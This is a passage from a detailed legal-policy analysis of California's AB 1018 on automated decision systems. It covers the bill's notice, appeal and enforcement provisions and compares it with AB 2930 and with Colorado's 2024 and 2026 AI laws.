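The notices posed a particular problem for staffing firms, which search their own databases, job boards and the wider internet. CalChamber's coalition argued that these firms would have to notify everyone the software had passed over, including people who never applied. The objection to advance notice rested partly on a misreading of the bill, which required notice before the final decision, not before the software ran. But a notice on an agency's website would hardly reach someone who had never heard of the agency. The coalition also said that firms could have had to provide thousands of individual explanations a day.

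The September 5 amendments exempted "the sorting by a covered ADS of resumes based on bona fide occupational qualifications" from the explanation requirement. In employment law, that term refers to a narrow defense that lets an employer hire by sex or religion, for example, when the job requires it. The drafters probably meant ordinary job requirements, such as a nursing license, but they didn't define the term.

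The exception did not cover correction or appeal. Under the September 2025 version, a job seeker could have read about those rights in the general notice. Under the August 2026 version, an employer with more than 25 employees would still have had to hear her appeal, but would not have had to tell her at any stage that she could appeal.

Lenders objected mainly to the appeals, saying they would bring back manual underwriting, where a person assesses the loan. Their coalition added that automated underwriting and credit scoring had no "usable or scalable" manual alternative. It also said that federal law already requires creditors to explain denials and let people dispute inaccurate information.

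The lenders' objection overstates what the bill required. The bill required deployers to review an appeal but did not specify how, so a lender could probably have complied by correcting the data and running its software again. The objection would have been much stronger if the bill had included a right to have a person reconsider the loan. The lenders' exemption from the developer's duties did not affect appeals.

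A deployer that already had to send a "substantially similar" notice under another law did not have to send a second one under AB 1018. A 2026 provision let creditors rely on their notices under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act if those notices contained all the information AB 1018 required, but such notices would have complied anyway. The provision's next sentence seems broader, excusing any creditor that complies with those federal laws from sending a separate notice. It is unclear which sentence would have prevailed. The bill was clearer about schools, which could use the notice and correction procedures they already had under FERPA, the federal student privacy law.

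### Who could have enforced the bill

If the landlord ignored all of this, the applicant could not have sued it under AB 1018, which let only public officials sue. CalChamber's coalition wrote that it appreciated the absence of a private right of action. The bill did not expressly rule out a suit under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people who have lost money sue over business practices that another law forbids, so the applicant might have tried that. Otherwise she could only have complained to a public official, who might not have acted.

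Under the September 2025 version, her case could have gone to the Attorney General, district attorneys, the Civil Rights Department, some city prosecutors or, for employment decisions, the Labor Commissioner. City attorneys and county counsel could also sue, but the July 2025 amendments had limited this to the largest cities and the counties that contain them. The coalition wanted a single enforcer, arguing that different offices would interpret a vague law differently. The August 28 amendments left only the Attorney General to enforce the bill.

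That would have made the rules more consistent but left fewer people to enforce them. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, asked for three more deputy attorneys general to work on the bill, plus support staff and outside experts, according to estimates that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reprinted in 2025. The Civil Rights Department had expected to add eight positions, but the final text gave it no power to sue.

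A court could have ordered a violator to comply and to pay legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. The bill provided no damages for the applicant and did not define "violation". If the landlord failed to send explanations to 1,250 rejected applicants, the maximum penalty would be $25,000 if that counted as one violation, or $31.25 million if it counted as 1,250. The coalition objected to the missing definition and noted that penalties under California's main privacy law were $2,500, or $7,500 for intentional violations. The September 5 amendments listed factors for courts to consider, such as the severity of the misconduct and the defendant's net worth, but did not specify how to count violations.

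The coalition also claimed, wrongly at least as a reading of the later text, that the bill would effectively impose strict liability for disparate impact, so that a clinic could be fined because its software produced different results for different groups. The bill required developers to document such differences but did not itself prohibit them.

The September 2025 version would also have let the Attorney General require a developer, deployer or auditor to hand over an unredacted impact assessment within 30 days. Each day of use without submitting it would have been an additional violation, so a vendor that was 30 days late could have faced up to $750,000 in penalties. The Attorney General could have shared assessments with other enforcers, but the bill exempted the assessments from public records requests, so the applicant could not have obtained one that way. The August 21 amendments deleted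 the assessments and the Attorney General's power to request them.

A week later, the Senate added a chance to fix violations. If the Attorney General thought a cure was possible, the office would have had to send a notice and wait 60 days before suing. It could have skipped this step for knowing violations and repeat offenders. The provision would have expired on January 1, 2030.

The exception for repeat offenders was badly drafted. It applied when "a developer" had previously violated the law or received a notice, and mentioned deployers only in a later clause about whether they had cured the earlier violation. A landlord might therefore have argued that it was entitled to 60 days to cure each violation. A cure might not have helped the applicant either. If the landlord refused her an apartment in March, it could have sent her the missing explanation in October and paid no penalty.

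### Discrimination suits

The applicant could still have sued under existing law if she had evidence of discrimination. The gap between the two ethnic groups in the vendor's figures might amount to discrimination, though a mistaken eviction record does not by itself. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act covers both jobs and housing and allows claims based on disparate impact, which the Unruh Act generally does not. The explanation after the decision could have helped with a claim under either law, because she would have learned from it that software was involved.

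AB 1018 would have made a defendant's compliance with the bill "relevant to, but not conclusive of" whether the defendant had violated either law. Failing to comply would not by itself have created a presumption of unlawful intent under the Unruh Act. CalChamber's coalition still objected that a mere error in an assessment could become evidence of intentional discrimination, and wanted the change to the Unruh Act removed. On August 21, 2026, the Senate moved the provision to a separate section of the Civil Code but kept its wording.

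The rule could also have helped defendants. Under the September 2025 version, a vendor could have cited an assessment in which it looked for disparate impacts and considered alternatives, which would be reasonable evidence of good faith. After the Senate removed the assessments, complying mostly meant sending notices and handling corrections and appeals on time. A landlord could have cited in its defense that it sent notices on time, even if neither it nor the vendor ever checked the score for bias.

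## How the bill compares with AB 2930 and with Colorado's law

AB 1018 was Bauer-Kahan's third attempt to regulate this kind of software. The first, AB 331, passed two Assembly policy committees in 2023 but died when the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it. AB 331 would have let individuals sue deployers and required companies to send every impact assessment to the state's Civil Rights Department within 60 days of finishing it. She left both provisions out of her next bill, AB 2930, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930* (2024).

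That bill, AB 2930, got much further. The Assembly passed it 50–14, and it reached the Senate floor. On August 31, 2024, the last night of the session, the Senate moved it to the inactive file at Senator Thomas Umberg's request (CalMatters, *AB 2930*, 2024). About 15 minutes remained before the Legislature adjourned, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024). Like AB 1018 two years later, it died without a vote of the full Senate.

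### What AB 2930 would have required

The last text of AB 2930 is in *California AB 2930 (Automated decision systems)* (2024), from AGORA's archive of AI laws and bills. It required developers to assess a system before offering it, deployers to assess it before using it, and both to repeat their assessments every year. A deployer could rely on the developer's assessment if it had received the documentation, used the system as intended and not substantially modified it. Deployers with fewer than 55 employees were exempt unless the system had affected more than 999 people in the previous year.

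Each assessment had to analyze the risk of *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning the system's contribution to unlawful discrimination. The listed characteristics included age, which AB 1018's list later left out. If the assessment identified "a reasonable risk", the deployer could not use the system, and the developer could not offer it, until the risk was mitigated, a ban that AB 1018 did not include.

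An earlier draft of AB 2930 prohibited discriminatory tools regardless of what the assessment found. It defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified" differential treatment, and Google objected that this created a new category of illegal discrimination that applied only to software. By the version of June 24, 2024, "unjustified" had become "unlawful" and the ban depended on the company's own assessment, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930* (2024).

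This considerably weakened the ban, since a company that didn't look hard for discrimination was less likely to trigger it. The penalties made the problem worse, because a court could impose the $25,000 civil penalty only for a violation involving algorithmic discrimination. A company that just skipped its assessment risked an injunction and legal fees, but not the civil penalty. Before seeking an injunction, the Civil Rights Department had to give the company 45 days to fix the violation.

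People would have received a notice before the decision, with a summary of the latest impact assessment, and a "simple and actionable explanation" of the main factors afterwards. They could have corrected wrong data, but the bill gave them no right of appeal. They could also have asked for an alternative to the software, but only if the decision was based solely on its output and an alternative was technically feasible. That option would not have applied if, for example, a recruiter looked at a score and then used her own judgment.

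Amendments on August 15, 2024, narrowed AB 2930 to employment, as Zweifel-Keegan explained that month in *A view from DC*. The bill had previously covered housing, education, health care, financial services and several other fields as well. The amendments also removed government bodies from its scope, and they dropped the Attorney General's power to sue and the privacy agency's access to assessments. Zweifel-Keegan cited a Bloomberg report that the aim may have been to cut the bill's cost. The final text left enforcement to the Civil Rights Department through civil suits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later wrote that the department could also have enforced the bill administratively, but the final text contains no such power.

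In April 2024, a coalition of sympathetic critics, including TechEquity and SEIU California, asked Bauer-Kahan to leave the management of existing workers out of the bill. The narrowed final version instead covered little besides hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal and task allocation.

### What changed in AB 1018

The same coalition also asked for independent auditors, and AB 1018 required them a year later. Microsoft and Workday, which makes hiring software, had supported AB 2930 when it let companies assess themselves.

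AB 1018 restored the long list of fields, brought government bodies back in, added a right of appeal and let more public officials sue. AB 2930 had applied only where the software was a "substantial factor" in a decision, meaning it could alter the outcome. AB 1018 instead applied to software that helped "make or facilitate" a decision, a standard that is easier to prove but also covers a larger number of minor tools.

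AB 2930 would have required a detailed governance program with an annual review, while AB 1018 only required companies to name an employee to oversee compliance. AB 1018 also replaced the deployer's own assessment with an outside audit, which the Senate deleted in July 2025, and dropped the exemption for small deployers. The Assembly committee argued that a start-up with a handful of employees can build a widely used system, so it preferred to count the people affected rather than employees.

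AB 1018 at first let people opt out of the software even where a human made the final decision, a much broader right than AB 2930's alternative. The July 2025 amendments removed this right. As the bill stood in September 2025, a job applicant would have had fewer options before a decision than under AB 2930, but more options after it.

AB 1018 was also weaker on discrimination itself, since a company could document a disparity and keep using the system. But its $25,000 penalty applied to any violation, including a missing assessment, so it was probably the more threatening bill for a company inclined to ignore the paperwork.

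### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado enacted a similar law, SB 24-205, on May 17, 2024, while AB 2930 was pending. Zweifel-Keegan calls AB 331 a "common ancestor" of the Colorado act, AB 2930 and a failed Connecticut bill, and Bloomberg Law reported that Bauer-Kahan's efforts had helped inspire Colorado's law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee later pointed out that Colorado made companies disclose when they were withholding trade secrets, and Bauer-Kahan agreed to add similar protections to AB 2930.

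The table compares the September 2025 version of AB 1018 with Colorado's law as enacted in 2024.

| | AB 1018, September 2025 version | Colorado SB 24-205 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for coverage | Software that profiles people and assists or replaces human judgment, in 16 fields | AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a decision in eight fields |
| Duty of reasonable care | None | Developers and deployers |
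| Risk-management program | None | Deployers |
| Who assesses | Developer, every year | Deployer, every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification |
| Outside audit | Developers, from 2030 | None |
| Notice | Before and after the decision | Before the decision, with reasons after an adverse one |
| Correction and appeal | After any decision; no human reviewer required | After an adverse decision; human review of appeals if technically feasible |
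| Small-business exemption | None | Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program and assessment, on conditions |
| Enforcer | Attorney General, Civil Rights Department, Labor Commissioner and some local public lawyers | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $25,000 per violation | $20,000 per violation |

EPIC described AB 1018 as similar to the Colorado act, which is true of the notices and appeals, but the two assigned the assessment to different companies. AB 1018 would have required the vendor to test its product once for all its customers, while the Colorado act would have required each deployer, such as a landlord, to consider how the product worked in its own business. Colorado's approach was better suited to catching a tool that performs badly on a particular group of applicants. It would also have been more expensive, because many deployers would have had to assess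 the same product.

### Preventing discrimination or documenting it

The larger difference was that Colorado required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. A company that complied with specified provisions of the act was presumed to have used reasonable care, as Plural Policy's *SB 24-205* (2024) explains for developers, but the Attorney General could try to rebut that presumption by showing that the company's precautions were inadequate.

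In the invented example from earlier, a tenant-screening score accepts 60% of applicants from one ethnic group and 42% from another. If the score ignored dismissed eviction filings, it would accept 52% of the second group.

Under AB 1018, the vendor could record the gap and sell the score unchanged. Under Colorado's law, it could also sell the score, but the Attorney General could argue that a careful vendor would have given up one point of accuracy to close more than half of the gap. Under AB 2930, before the August 2024 amendments removed housing from the bill, the vendor would have had to decide whether the gap posed a reasonable risk of *unlawful* discrimination and, if so, mitigate that risk before offering the score to new customers.

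AB 1018 had the advantage of requiring facts from companies instead of legal judgments, and an official can check whether a company has recorded those facts. Colorado's "reasonable care" standard is vaguer, and a company might not learn what it required until someone sued. Google argued in 2024 that a separate enforcement mechanism would create confusion because existing civil rights law already prohibits discrimination, with or without AI.

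Relying on existing law is a weakness because somebody has to notice the discrimination first. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, and the Attorney General would have needed a reason to request a particular vendor's assessment. Colorado required developers and deployers to report discrimination to its Attorney General within 90 days of discovering it. This seems to be an advantage of the Colorado law, although it also gave companies a reason not to look for discrimination.

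The two approaches might have been closer in practice than they look. Colorado's presumption favored companies that completed their documentation, and AB 1018's documentation could have become evidence in a discrimination suit. It is hard to say which would have prevented more discrimination, because Colorado replaced its law before it could take effect.

### Delay, litigation and replacement

Colorado's SB 24-205 was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but lawmakers postponed it to June 30, 2026, in a special session in August 2025. On April 27, 2026, a federal court issued a temporary restraining order against enforcement while a legal challenge was pending, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

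Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, less than seven weeks before the old law's start date. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that the bill had broad bipartisan support and that lawmakers had been trying to revise the 2024 law since its signing. The new duties on developers start January 1, 2027. The Attorney General must adopt rules on notices, correction and human review by the same date, so businesses may have little time to adapt.

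The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, replaces the duty of care, the risk-management program and the yearly assessments with documentation, notices and individual rights. Developers must tell deployers a system's purpose, the kinds of data they trained it on and its known limitations. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also points to a provision that voids contract clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of the technology, such as a clause making a landlord pay for a vendor's discrimination.

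### SB 26-189 and the August 2026 version

Three months later, the California Senate cut AB 1018 in much the same way. The final version covers the same seven broad fields as Colorado's new act. Both define a consequential decision as a "decision, determination, or action" about a person that relates to providing something, or to access to it or eligibility, selection or compensation for it. Both require a "clear and conspicuous" notice beforehand and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, a description of the software's role.

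The wording is too close to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show which state borrowed from the other, if either did. Drafters in both states could have worked from the same industry or advocacy proposal.

The details differ in ways that would have mattered to a rejected rental applicant:

| | Colorado SB 26-189 | AB 1018, August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| When she learns that she can seek a review | In the notice, within 30 days | On request, up to 30 business days after she asks |
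| Her deadline to seek one | None stated | 30 business days |
| Deadline for the landlord's answer | None stated | 30 business days |
| Who reviews the decision | A trained person with authority to change it | Not specified |
| Main limit on the right | Only as far as "commercially reasonable" | Only deployers with more than 25 employees |

Colorado's version is better for her on the most important point, because a reviewer there must consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". The landlord therefore could not just run the same software again, and the reviewer would presumably see from the court record that the eviction case involved someone else.

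California's bill had firmer deadlines than Colorado's law. Colorado's law also uses the phrase "commercially reasonable," which a landlord with thousands of applicants might cite to argue that reviewing each rejection costs too much. Unless the Attorney General's rules or a court limits that argument, the companies that reject the most people could have the strongest case for not reviewing their decisions.

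Colorado also drafted some of the shared provisions more carefully. Its law clearly requires a lender's federal notice to meet the state's own requirements too, while AB 1018 left this unclear. AB 1018 excluded every spreadsheet, but Colorado excludes only those that require human analysis and do not use machine learning. Colorado excludes chatbots only if they are not "intended by a person" for consequential decisions and have a use policy that prohibits using them for such decisions. That exclusion does not seem to cover an employer who pastes résumés into a chatbot to pick the best five.

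AB 1018 remained somewhat broader in coverage than Colorado's act, which applies when the software's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. AB 1018 kept the word "assist". A score would usually meet either test, but the difference would matter if a leasing agent could show that she had ignored the score and would have rejected the applicant anyway.

### What applies in California without AB 1018

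California businesses still face some rules on automated decisions. SB 947, which Newsom signed in autumn 2026, limits employers' reliance on AI when they discipline or dismiss workers. It passed the Senate 29–9, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, and businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the rules on it. Those rules cover financial services, housing, education, employment and health care, but only for businesses large enough, or dependent enough on personal data, to fall under the state's privacy law. Businesses must give people notice before using the technology, access to information about how it works, and a way to opt out, though they can often avoid the opt-out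 by offering an appeal to a human. The rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The landlord in the example could avoid them if its leasing agent understood the score, weighed it with other information and had the authority to overrule it.
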